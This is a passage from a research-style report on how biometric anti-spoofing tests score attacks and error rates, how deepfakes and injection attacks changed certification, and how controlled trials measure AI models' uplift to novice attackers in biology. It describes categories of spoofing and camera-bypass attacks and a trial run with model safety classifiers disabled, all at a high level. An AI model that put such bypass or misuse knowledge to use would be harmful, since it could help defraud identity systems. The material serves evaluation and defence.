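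Common Criteria's own worked example shows how much judgement the scoring takes. An attacker tries to guess a four-digit code at an unguarded terminal. The digits must all be different, which leaves 5,040 codes, and the system bans 14 runs such as 1234, which leaves 5,026. The attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking the terminal. On average he has to try half the codes, which takes about 42 hours.

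The handbook gives this attack 1 point, but it also describes the access as "easy", which should bring the total to 2, with 1 point for easy access and 1 for taking more than a day. Easy access is also supposed to last less than a day, and 42 hours is longer, so one evaluator could call the access moderate and reach 5. Another could call it unlimited, because nobody guards the terminal, and reach 1. The handbook also describes a score of 1 as below Basic, although its table counts 0 to 9 as Basic. The score doesn't affect the result here, because a product that falls to such an attack fails at every level. Near the boundary between two bands, however, a 4-point difference could decide whether a product gets its certificate.

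Developers also have an interest in high scores, because a product can keep its certificate despite a successful attack if the attack is difficult enough. ENISA has the laboratory justify its scores and lets the developer challenge them. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. A laboratory's experience can bias scores downward, because a team that has made fifty masks will find the next one easy. ENISA therefore tells laboratories to rate an attack as if outsiders were performing it.

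Better definitions would help, but they are hard to write. In comments in CEN's draft, reviewers object that "affordable" equipment is undefined, and that an attacker can pay a public service to make a sophisticated mask without owning the machines. One reviewer asks whether a headset that costs about $3,500, or $6,000 once imported, has a "reasonable price". FIDO's levels have a similar gap. Specialised equipment appears under both B and C, so the rule doesn't determine which level applies when that equipment is the only demanding factor.

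### Do the factors really add up?

An attack that takes a layman seven months with ordinary equipment gets 19 points, all for time. An attack that takes several kinds of expert two weeks with bespoke equipment gets 17: 2 for time, 8 for expertise and 7 for equipment. Both are Moderate, but a patient hobbyist could manage only the first. Adding the points treats time, expertise and equipment as interchangeable, and a particular attacker may be unable to substitute one for another.

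The factors also affect one another. Common Criteria acknowledges that expertise or equipment can replace time, and tells evaluators to use the combination with the lowest score. It also warns that its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The silicone mask example changed only the expertise, but a beginner with a kit might well need two months where the expert needed three weeks. Time would then be worth 7 points instead of 4, and the total would be 12, which is one band below the original score instead of two.

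ENISA's scheme adds up points, but an attack that requires bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate whatever its total score. This partly applies FIDO's rule, and it seems sensible because few thieves own specialized equipment such as an electron microscope.

Scoring attacks one at a time can also make a product look safer than it is. Common Criteria points out that one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so a product with several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower overall rating.

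### Scores go out of date

An attack can become easier while the product stays the same, for example when someone releases a free tool or the price of a machine falls. The FIDO Alliance expects to revise its levels as knowledge of attacks spreads, as it has already had to do for deepfakes. Some of its boundaries depend on prices. A fingerprint mould from a 3D printer that costs less than $500 is Level B, while one from an expensive high-resolution printer is Level C. Once high-resolution printers cost less than $500, price will no longer separate the two levels. iBeta's limits of $30 and $300 have the same weakness.

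In 2009, Ruiz Gualda argued in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that Common Criteria ratings lagged behind what attackers could already learn from public sources. Under the handbook of the time, evaluators at the two lowest levels of testing weren't expected to know particular conference papers or detailed university theses, though attackers could read all of them. Ruiz Gualda also contrasted laboratories, which have limited resources, with expert attackers who have as much time as they like.

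Standards bodies update their methods. ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition of its general methodology for security evaluations in May. *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, describes a proposed table of attack potential for image recognition based on deep learning, which would cover face recognition. But a new table doesn't rescore the attacks behind an old certificate. Under CEN's draft, certificates expire after a fixed period set by each scheme, so a phone could keep its certificate even after an attack that once required an expert became easy for a layman.

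## What do the error rates mean?

The points and levels in the previous section describe how much effort an attack takes. Testers separately report how often it works, as a percentage for each species of fake. They use several percentages, depending on which part of the product they are testing and whose presentations they are counting.

### One small test

Suppose a laboratory tests a fingerprint reader with a single gelatin recipe. Testers present copies of volunteers' fingers 100 times, and the volunteers present their own fingers 200 times. The spoof detector passes 12 of the 100 copies as live. Nine of those 12 also match the finger they imitate, so the reader accepts them. Of the 200 genuine presentations, the detector flags 6 as fakes, and the matcher rejects 4 more because the finger was wet or badly placed. These invented counts give five rates:

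| Rate | How to calculate it | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| APCER | Fakes of one species that the detector passes ÷ presentations of that species | 12/100 = 12% |
| BPCER | Genuine presentations that the detector flags ÷ genuine presentations | 6/200 = 3% |
| IAPAR | Fakes of one species that the whole system accepts ÷ presentations of that species | 9/100 = 9% |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Genuine presentations that the whole system rejects ÷ genuine presentations | 10/200 = 5% |
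| Relative IAPAR (RIAPAR) | IAPAR + FRR | 9% + 5% = 14% |

Technical papers often write the first of these in symbols. The survey *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023) has

APCER = 1 − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where N is the number of presentations of one species. Each R is 1 if the detector classifies that presentation as an attack and 0 if it passes it as genuine. Here 88 of the 100 values are 1, so the APCER is 1 − 0.88, or 12 per cent. For BPCER, N counts genuine presentations and the formula has no "1 −", because flagging a genuine finger is the mistake. The survey's own description of BPCER, as the rate at which live fingerprints are classified correctly, has this backwards.

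Older papers call IAPAR the IAPMR, with "match" in place of "accept". RIAPAR is newer, and ISO/IEC added it to the standard in 2023.

### Passing as live without matching

Three of the gelatin copies fooled the detector but didn't open the reader, perhaps because their ridges had blurred. That is why the APCER is higher than the IAPAR. A company that sells only a detector doesn't know which matcher its customers will use, so it needs the APCER. Someone buying a finished phone cares more about the IAPAR.

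iBeta offers both kinds of test. Its Level 1 test of a detector alone has 900 presentations, spread over six species and ten people, while its whole-system test has 360, with six species and six people. Neither allows a single success. With the same fakes, the detector-only test is the harder one to pass, because a fake has only one check to get through.

A system can also have a low IAPAR even though its detector is weak. If a reader's APCER is 60 per cent and its IAPAR is 5 per cent, the matcher is stopping most of the fakes that the detector misses, perhaps only because the copies are poor. A thief with a sharper print could push the IAPAR towards 60 per cent without fooling the detector any more often.

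When both rates are calculated from the same single presentations, the IAPAR can't exceed the APCER. But the FIDO Alliance calculates IAPAR per transaction, in which the tester may present the fake several times, until it matches or the attempts run out. If the gelatin copy has a 9 per cent chance on each attempt and the product allows three, the chance per transaction could be as high as 25 per cent (1 − 0.91³). One vendor's rate per attempt therefore isn't comparable with another's rate per transaction.

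A thief may also get several transactions. FIDO gives the example of a device that allows five before asking for a PIN, and it advises laboratories to switch such limits off during the test. If fakes succeed in 7 per cent of transactions and the transactions are independent, a thief who gets five has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each fake either always works or never does, his chance stays at 7 per cent.

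ISO/IEC defines a separate non-response rate for fakes that get no reaction from the product, which helps in interpreting the other rates. If 40 of the 100 gelatin copies had got no response, the IAPAR would still be 9 per cent, but the 9 successes would be 15 per cent of the copies the product responded to. There is also a separate rate for concealers, which is the share of their attempts that the system rejects.

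### Weighing fakes against owners

Suppose the laboratory makes the same detector stricter, so that it passes only 2 of the 100 copies, both of which match, but flags 40 of the 200 genuine presentations. The matcher still rejects 4 more genuine presentations.

| Setting | APCER | BPCER | IAPAR | FRR | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 3% | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Stricter | 2% | 20% | 2% | 22% | 24% |

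The stricter setting looks far better if you compare only IAPAR, but it locks out owners more than a fifth of the time. ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detectors, recommends RIAPAR because a vendor can't improve it simply by rejecting more people.

*Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), which credits the measure to Scherhag and colleagues, writes it in a way that makes it easier to interpret. With the matcher's false non-match rate (FNMR) as the measure of rejected owners, the formula is

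RIAPAR = 1 + (IAPMR − (1 − FNMR)).

The part in the outer brackets is the acceptance rate for fakes minus the acceptance rate for owners. If the system accepts both equally often, as it does when it accepts everybody or nobody, RIAPAR is 100 per cent. A system that accepts every owner and rejects every fake scores zero.

The sum of the two error rates treats a thief who gets in and an owner who has to try again as equally bad, and few banks would accept that. It also depends on which species of fake the laboratory used. Ngan and colleagues avoid weighting the errors by fixing one and reporting the other. For uses such as airport gates, where delays are a serious problem, they report the APCER when the detector flags 1 per cent of genuine faces. For uses such as bank accounts, they report the BPCER when it misses 1 per cent of fakes. The FIDO Alliance sets separate limits for fakes and false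 rejections, and makes the vendor keep one threshold for all the tests so that it can't use a strict setting for fakes and a lenient one for owners.

Recent results suggest that many vendors favour convenience over catching fakes. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (2026) describes a test for the US Department of Homeland Security in which 12 detectors judged images without asking the user to do anything. Eight met at least the minimum standard for wrongly flagging genuine users (BPCER), but only one met it for missing fakes (APCER). That one, from Paravision, missed 1.7 per cent of fakes and flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Of six other detectors that did ask the user to do something, one missed no fakes but narrowly exceeded the 5 per cent limit for flagging genuine users.

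### The most successful fake in each band

A test with 14 species produces 14 APCERs, but a buyer would like a single figure. ISO/IEC uses the highest APCER among the species within a band of attack potential, which it calls the "APCER at the given attack potential". It defines an IAPAR at a given attack potential in the same way. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion Regression* (2019) gives the rule without the bands, as the maximum APCER over all species. If a detector misses 2 per cent of printed photos, 3 per cent of photos on a phone and 16 per cent of photos on a tablet, all within one band, the average is 7 per cent, but the APCER for the band is 16 per cent.

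The case for the maximum is that attackers choose. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2020), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers*, model an attacker who knows roughly how often the detector catches each species and picks the one with the highest expected pay-off:

u = r(1 − p) − fp − c.

Here r is the reward for success, p the probability that the detector catches the fake, f the penalty for failing, and c the cost of the fake. If every fake costs the same, the attacker always picks the species of fake with the lowest p, so the detector's performance on the other species provides no protection.

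The maximum needs a band because fakes differ in cost. Suppose Anna's phone is worth $500 to a thief and a failed attempt costs him $10. A printed photo costs $1 and the phone detects it 90 per cent of the time, so he can expect to gain $40. A mask costs $300 and the phone detects it half the time, so he can expect to lose $55. He uses the photo, even though the mask succeeds five times as often. If the phone gave him access to $50,000, he would buy the mask.

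Khodabakhsh and Akhtar leave these costs out of their main analysis and assume that an attacker can use anything within his budget. They suggest grouping attackers by budget or expertise and scoring the detector against each group's best attack, which is close to what the bands do. They also assume that the attacker learns the detection rates by trial and error and from other attackers. That seems reasonable for a gang with many phones to practice on, but less so for someone who has just found Anna's phone on a train.

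Taking the maximum also tends to overstate the true error rate. If a product's true rate were 3 per cent for all 14 species and the laboratory presented each one 150 times, chance alone would typically give the worst species about 8 errors, or over 5 per cent. A laboratory that tries more species will tend to report a higher maximum for the same product.

### Two systems and ten recipes

ISO/IEC shows how misleading an average can be with an example of two systems that face the same ten species:

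| Share of fakes missed | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine species | 0% | 15% |
| The tenth species | 100% | 15% |
| Average | 10% | 15% |
| Most successful species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but in a security analysis ISO/IEC ranks it below System 2, because anyone who learns of the tenth recipe can get in every time. If attackers can't use that recipe, System 1 is better, since they can beat System 2 with any of the ten.

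If each attacker gets one try, System 1 lets in the share of attackers who use the tenth recipe, and System 2 lets in 15 per cent whatever recipe they use. System 1 is therefore safer as long as fewer than 15 per cent of attackers use the tenth recipe. If attackers picked a recipe at random, only 10 per cent would use it. If somebody posted a video about the tenth recipe, enough attackers would probably switch to it to make System 2 safer.

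The standard's example leaves out repeated tries, which change the answer. An attacker who gets five independent tries has about a 56 per cent chance of beating System 2 with any recipe (1 − 0.85⁵). System 1 still stops the first nine recipes every time, so it remains more secure than System 2 until more than 56 per cent of attackers know the tenth.

The effort each recipe takes matters as well. Suppose the first nine are printed photos and the tenth is an expert's mask. System 1's rate is then 0 per cent in the lower band and 100 per cent in the higher one, while System 2's is 15 per cent in both. A shop that worries about casual thieves could reasonably choose System 1, and a bank with wealthy customers should choose System 2. If the tenth recipe were another photo, all ten would fall in the lower band, and System 1 would have the worse rate there.

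### FIDO's pass marks

The FIDO Alliance applies its limits to each species separately. At the stricter certification levels, the IAPAR may not exceed 7 per cent, so a product can make at most 10 errors in the 150 transactions for each species. At the looser levels, the limit is 15 per cent, which allows at most 22 errors. System 1 would fail at every level because of the tenth species. An early draft of the rules, from January 2018, would have allowed rates of up to 50 per cent for a couple of species.

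Products that check identity remotely, by comparing a selfie with an identity document, must have an error rate of no more than 7 per cent for each species and 4 per cent overall, which is 84 errors in 2,100 transactions. A product that made 10 errors on each of the 14 species would meet the first limit but exceed the second, with 140 errors in total. A product can still pass with 10 errors on each of eight species if it makes no more than 4 on the other six combined. One passage in FIDO's requirements says "less than 4%" and another allows exactly 4 per cent, so a product with 84 errors passes under only one of them.

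iBeta is stricter, with no successes at Level 1 and 1 per cent at Level 2. Its guide doesn't specify whether the 1 per cent applies to each species or to the whole test. In a detector-only test with 750 presentations, 1 per cent overall would allow seven successes. If all seven came from one of the five species, that species would have an APCER of almost 5 per cent.

Whether a product passes depends partly on luck. If a recipe's true success rate is 7 per cent and the transactions are independent, a product has a 52 per cent chance of making 10 errors or fewer. A better product, with a true rate of 4 per cent for all 14 recipes, has only about a 57 per cent chance of staying within the limit on every recipe. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits for this reason.

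### Fifteen casts are not 150

Ten errors in 150 tries is 6.7 per cent, but another 150 tries would probably give a different figure. If the tries were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from about 4 to 12 per cent. A product that just meets the 7 per cent limit could therefore have a true rate well above it. With no errors in 150 tries, the interval would run from 0 to about 2.5 per cent.

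The tries aren't independent, because the laboratory makes only 15 casts and presents each one ten times. In the extreme case, each cast either always works or never does. Ten errors would then mean that one cast out of 15 worked, and the other nine tries with it added no information. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tries as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of tries, m is the number per cast and ρ is the correlation between two tries with the same cast. This table shows what that does to the intervals:

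| Correlation | Equivalent independent tries | 95% interval for 10 errors | 95% interval for no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 4% to 12% | 0% to 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 54 | 2.5% to 17% | 0% to 7% |
| 1 | 15 | 1% to 30% | 0% to 20% |

The real correlation probably lies between the extremes. FIDO tells testers to allow some natural variation in how they present each fake, which should lower the correlation. The laboratory's log would help estimate it, because ten errors from one cast would suggest a much higher correlation than one error from each of ten casts.

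The FIDO Alliance takes account of this for ordinary mistakes with genuine fingers and faces, but for fakes the laboratory just counts the errors. The laboratory uses bootstrapping to judge how often a product accepts strangers or rejects its owner. It draws people at random from its own test group, with repeats allowed, then draws from each person's transactions and calculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. The product passes if the upper end of an 80 per cent confidence interval is below the limit.

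The same 80 per cent standard would make the spoof test much harder to pass. Even if all 150 tries were independent, a product could make at most 7 errors under a 7 per cent limit, instead of 10. If repeated tries with one cast added no information, even a product that made no errors would fail. For a test with no errors, FIDO calculates the upper limit as 1.61 divided by the number of independent trials, which is 10.7 per cent for 15 people. With the 25 people that FIDO required until 2021, it would have been 6.4 per cent, just inside the 7 per cent limit. More presentations of the same casts can't make up for having fewer people, so a laboratory that wants a more precise rate needs casts of more people.

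### When another laboratory repeats the test

These intervals cover only chance variation within one laboratory. In a second laboratory, different people would pour the gelatin and press it on the sensor. According to ISO/IEC, pressure, position and the characteristics of the person presenting the fake can affect the result, and practice with a material can raise the APCER. ISO/IEC therefore cautions that a rate above zero proves only that the fake can work, and that another laboratory may not get the same figure.

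*Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) summarises the practical advice in the standard's 2017 edition, which is that testers should treat a type of fake as successful if it works even once, and should report their own skill along with the error rates. On that view, going from no successes to one matters more than going from 5 to 10 per cent, since a patient attacker could raise either rate. iBeta's Level 1 uses the same reasoning. FIDO's limits make more sense for attackers who get only a few tries and have no time to practise.

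Small changes in how a fake is presented can have large effects on error rates. Ngan and colleagues tested detectors on pictures of people holding up a printed photo or a tablet. When the picture showed the edges of the photo and the hands holding it, four detectors missed none of the fakes while flagging 1 per cent of genuine faces. When the researchers zoomed in to cut out the edges and hands, error rates rose for every detector, in some cases by a lot. Two laboratories could therefore get different rates from the same photo if they held it at different distances from the camera.

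The rates for genuine users also shift with the test conditions. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial face detectors with 634 volunteers and three models of phone. The vendors had set their detectors to flag about 1 per cent of genuine faces. The researchers scored each detector by the BPCER on its worst phone, much as a spoof test uses the worst species, and checked whether it was below 3 per cent. Seven detectors were below 3 per cent in office light with staff guiding the volunteers, four when an app took the picture automatically, and only one in dim light. One detector flagged nobody in office light, but in dim light it flagged 66 per cent of the volunteers on an iPhone and 4 per cent on a Samsung.

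Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives each detector, and each phone used with it, its own baseline error rate. For a typical detector with a BPCER of 1.4 per cent in office light, the model estimates a BPCER of 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in dim light. These estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the model has no term for individual volunteers, although the same people appear in the pictures from all three phones.

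Neither study measured how much results differ when two laboratories run the same spoof test. But if lighting alone can nearly quadruple an error rate, error rates of 5 per cent from one laboratory and 9 per cent from another give a buyer little reason to think the first product is better. A comparison is much more reliable when the same testers present the same fakes to both products under the same conditions.

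## What happened to spoof tests when generative tools arrived?

Generative AI has changed the fakes an attacker can make. A thief with one photo of Anna could once show her phone only a still picture. With a deepfake tool, a program that generates realistic video or sound of a real person, he can turn the photo into a video in which she blinks, smiles or speaks. The FIDO Alliance has graded such videos since 2020 and has since lowered the grade.

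### From Level C to Level A

In June 2019, the FIDO Alliance's list of face attacks did not include deepfakes. The hardest attacks, at Level C, were 3D-printed faces and masks made of materials such as silicone. The Alliance also put voice synthesizers at Level C. These programs model someone's voice from recordings and can then generate any speech in that voice.

By October 2020, the FIDO Alliance had added videos that animate a photo of the victim, also at Level C. It had moved cheap, widely available voice synthesizers down to Level B and left the more sophisticated ones at Level C. It still used these grades in December 2021 and January 2023.

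The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to Levels A and B in version 3.1 of its rules, dated 3 August 2023. Under version 4.1, from January 2025, a video made with a cheap, widely available tool is Level A if the tool needs only one photo, and Level B if it needs several photos or video frames. Videos from more sophisticated tools are Level C.

| Edition | Video that a cheap tool makes from one photo | Cheap voice synthesizer |
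|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Not listed | C, like all synthesizers |
| October 2020 to January 2023 | C, like all animated photos | B |
| January 2025 | A | B |

Laboratories have to test only Levels A and B, so before August 2023 a product could earn a certificate without being tested against an animated photo. Deepfakes are now on the list, but laboratories pick which species to test and don't have to include one.

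The editions also retain some outdated text. Level C in version 4.1 still has the sentence about animating a photo, which overlaps with the new entry in Level A. The summary table in the January 2023 edition lists "voice synthesizer" at Level C, although the detailed list puts cheap synthesizers at Level B. A laboratory that relied on the summary could have left out the cheap ones.

### Why the lower grade means less effort

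FIDO's definitions of the levels hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, so the animated photo's new grade reflects a change in the attack. By placing it at Level A, the FIDO Alliance in effect judged that an unskilled person could now make one in a day from a picture on social media. The change came from what the Alliance describes as "readily available, inexpensive deepfake tools."

The tools also weakened the distinction between photos and videos. A genuine video of Anna is Level B only because it is harder to find than a photo. A thief with a cheap tool that makes videos from photos doesn't need to find a genuine one, so on FIDO's scale a generated video of Anna now takes less effort than a real one.

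The fall from C to A compares a cheap AI tool with an older, more difficult one, since FIDO's 2020 entry already described animation as work for "sophisticated computer vision". A thief without any AI would look for a real video, which is Level B, so the cheap tool's uplift over no AI is one level, not two. The uplift may be larger if the phone asks its owner to smile or say a phrase, because a video from Anna's holiday is unlikely to contain the right response.

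### Why it is only a coarse record

A drop in grade from C to A doesn't show how much the time needed to animate a photo fell. It could have fallen from eight days to twenty hours, or from two months to five minutes.

The date is imprecise too, because the previous version came out in March 2022 and the tools could have become easy to use well before the FIDO Alliance changed the grade. The revision history records the change in one line and cites no experiment. The grade is a committee's judgement, though Version 4.1's editors may know the tools well. They work for Clarkson University, Amazon, the FIDO Alliance and iProov, which sells face verification.

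The grade for voices shows how hard such judgements are to check. The FIDO Alliance still rates a cheap synthesizer that learns from short recordings as Level B, even though it treats an ordinary voice recording as easy to get, like a photo. The committee may think synthesizers take more skill than face tools, or it may not have reconsidered them recently. Timing beginners as they use both kinds of tool would help settle the question.

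A low level also doesn't mean the attack works. A deepfake on a flat screen may be easy to make but fail every time against a phone that maps the depth of the face.

### Video that never passes in front of the camera

Suppose a fraudster wants to open a bank account in Anna's name. The bank's website asks for her identity card and then for a live picture from his webcam. He could show the webcam a deepfake of Anna on a screen, which would be a presentation attack. Or he could bypass the webcam with software that imitates one and sends the deepfake directly to the website, which would be an injection attack.

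*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the planned standard ISO/IEC 25456, defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts its features. Remote checks are an obvious target because the fraudster supplies the camera and controls the computer connected to it.

The draft separates the method from the instrument. The method is the way into the data stream, such as a fake webcam, and the instrument is the face or voice that the attacker sends through it. The instrument can be a deepfake or a stolen recording of the real person. The draft borrows the term "species" from spoof testing for a group of instruments made the same way, such as deepfake videos made with the same software. An attack type combines one method with one species, so four methods and five deepfake programs would give 20 attack types.

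A product needs to check both how a video reaches it and whether the video is synthetic. A product that recognises a fake webcam may miss the same deepfake when it arrives by another method. It may also miss a replayed genuine video, even if it recognises the output of a certain deepfake program.

Injection also lets one attacker reach more people. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts from the European Association for Biometrics describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small-scale. Once an attacker can push data into a system, he can repeat the attack in bulk. Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the test laboratory Ingenium, makes a similar point in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. He thinks the first injection is probably slightly harder than a presentation attack, but online communities now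 share methods, and one of them has 45,000 users.

Effort levels don't capture an attack's reach well. An attack that takes a week to prepare is Level B whether the attacker can use it once or ten thousand times. The ISO/IEC draft scores the discovery of an attack separately from its use, which helps somewhat because it shows that repeating the attack is easy. But the score still doesn't count victims, and misuse uplift is supposed to include reach.

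### Why a product can pass and stay exposed

Injection bypasses the sensor, so neither the ISO/IEC standard for spoof tests nor FIDO's own spoof tests cover it. For products that check identity remotely, version 4.1 requires the vendor to document its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents without attempting an attack. According to Allgrove, the FIDO Alliance had added requirements for injection detection to its certification of biometric components by early 2026.

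A good spoof detector may not help much against injected video, because some of the signs it detects come from presenting a fake to a camera. A screen in front of a camera can show its edges, reflect light or look flat. An injected video has no screen edges. Ngan and colleagues did not study injection, but the detectors they tested did worse without screen edges.

Some defences work against both kinds of attack. The FIDO Alliance gives the examples of shining coloured lights on the face in a random order and asking the user to say an unpredictable phrase. A recorded video won't contain the right response, so an attacker would have to generate one on the spot. The FIDO Alliance expects these checks to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers. As tools become faster, more attackers will probably be able to respond in time.

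### New tests for injection

In 2024 CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* describes a version with three levels of attack that could also apply to voice, iris and contactless fingerprint systems. According to Biometric Update, CEN/TS 18099 was still the only operational specification of its kind in July 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* reports that iBeta began offering tests against it that year.

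ISO/IEC 25456 builds on the European specification and is still in development. The European experts expect it to give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block. Early in 2026, Allgrove thought it would need almost another two years to mature.

Some rules already require protection or testing. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST added injection detection to the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those guidelines, has published matching criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. In Europe, companies that provide officially recognised trust services, such as electronic signatures, must meet testing rules by the end of 2026. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher accuracy, according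 to Singal (2026) in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*.

The new tests bring together two professions. An expert in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that biometric testers want to know how likely an attack is to succeed over many trials, while computer security testers ask "did I get in or not?" The second question suits injection better than gelatin fingers. Each press of a gelatin finger on a sensor is slightly different, but injecting the same file ten times sends the same data each time, so nine of those attempts add almost nothing unless the product varies its checks. A laboratory learns more by trying new methods and new deepfakes.

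The ISO/IEC draft leans towards the second question. Much as in Common Criteria, a product passes or fails depending on whether the evaluators can find and exploit a weakness and on how they rate the attack.

### How well do products stop generated faces?

Several companies announced good results in 2026. In February, iProov (2026) said its product was the first to reach the "High" level of CEN/TS 18099 and Level 4 of Ingenium's own scheme, which adds longer active testing and more complex attacks. In October, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported that another vendor's product had blocked every attack in a laboratory's injection test.

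These results suggest that a well-designed product can withstand a determined laboratory's attacks, but they don't establish an error rate for generated faces in general. Blocking all attacks means more if the laboratory tried 50 different deepfake programs than if it tried two. Companies also have more reason to announce a pass than a failure, so announcements alone can't show how the typical product performs.

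iProov reports that its product wrongly rejected 1.3 per cent of legitimate users, well below the specification's limit of 15 per cent. That limit is generous: it is three times the 5 per cent that the US Department of Homeland Security allowed in its test of face detectors.

There is less evidence from real use. In Biometric Update's *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform*, the head of the laboratory BixeLab describes a financial institution whose new digital service was "inundated" with deepfakes and other AI-enabled fraud within a week. This suggests that attackers are using generative tools. But it is one anecdote from a company that sells tests, and a large number of attempts doesn't imply a high success rate.

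Allgrove considers defences against presentation attacks fairly mature and effective, and thinks the industry's main fear in 2026 is injection. Allgrove may be overrating those defences, since few detectors in the Homeland Security test met the minimum standard for catching fakes.

None of these results measures how much the AI tool helped the attacker, because that requires a comparison with attackers who don't have it. Such a comparison could use the spoof test to measure success. In a hypothetical trial, researchers could give 100 beginners the same photo of a consenting volunteer and one day to make a fake. Half could use deepfake tools, and the other half only ordinary search engines and editing software. A laboratory would then present all the fakes to the same phone. If 3 of the 50 fakes made without deepfake tools unlocked it and 13 of the 50 made with them did, the uplift would be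 20 percentage points on that phone. The trial could also record how long each person took, which FIDO's levels only estimate.

Even that figure would depend on the phone. If the phone blocked every flat image, both groups might score zero, even though the tools had saved the second group hours of work. Researchers would need to report effort and success rate separately.

### Each score covers one route

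Suppose a bank's system accepts 2 per cent of fakes held up to the camera, and nobody has tested it against injected fakes. If half of all attackers inject their fakes, the overall success rate could be from 1 per cent, if every injection fails, to 51 per cent, if every injection works. A perfect spoof detector would lower both figures by only one percentage point.

If the bank's camera check is hard to beat, more attackers will try injection, which widens the possible range. If 90 per cent of them inject, the range runs from 0.2 to 90.2 per cent, even though the spoof detector hasn't changed.

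A vendor can deal with this by testing each route separately. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, describes a vendor that obtained certification for both presentation and injection attacks. Presentation and injection are only two of the nine points of attack on a biometric system identified in ISO/IEC's framework for spoof testing. An attacker might instead alter the stored template or the system's final decision. The ISO/IEC draft excludes the other points and the testing of cryptographic protections, so ordinary computer security tests have to cover them.

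A misuse evaluation would also have to specify how its testers reach the model. If they send harmful requests only through a chat window, the share that gets through doesn't apply to people who use a programming interface with different safeguards, let alone to people who download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards.

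## How much have AI models helped attackers in controlled studies?

Researchers in biology and cybersecurity have compared people using AI models with people using only the internet, a comparison missing from the deepfake tests. The AI users did much better at answering hard biology questions on a computer, but little or no better at completing long tasks, such as a series of laboratory procedures or a full cyberattack. These trials mostly used models from 2025, and the evidence on the stronger models of 2026 comes largely from their developers' own tests.

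### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so some already knew some biology.

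Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Together, these five tasks resembled the way scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. Filters blocked the internet group from using AI, including the summaries that search engines show above their results. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

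The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models help a user whom those classifiers don't stop.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

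The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, even on a one-sided test for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80 per cent compared with 63 per cent) and statistically significant. The comparison of all 153 participants is more trustworthy, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways other than AI access.

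Counting only finishers loses a lot of information when hardly anyone finishes, so Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. This result is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has also passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

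The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a little, though a tripling of success on a typical task looks unlikely.

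Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI came to think less of its help, while those in the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

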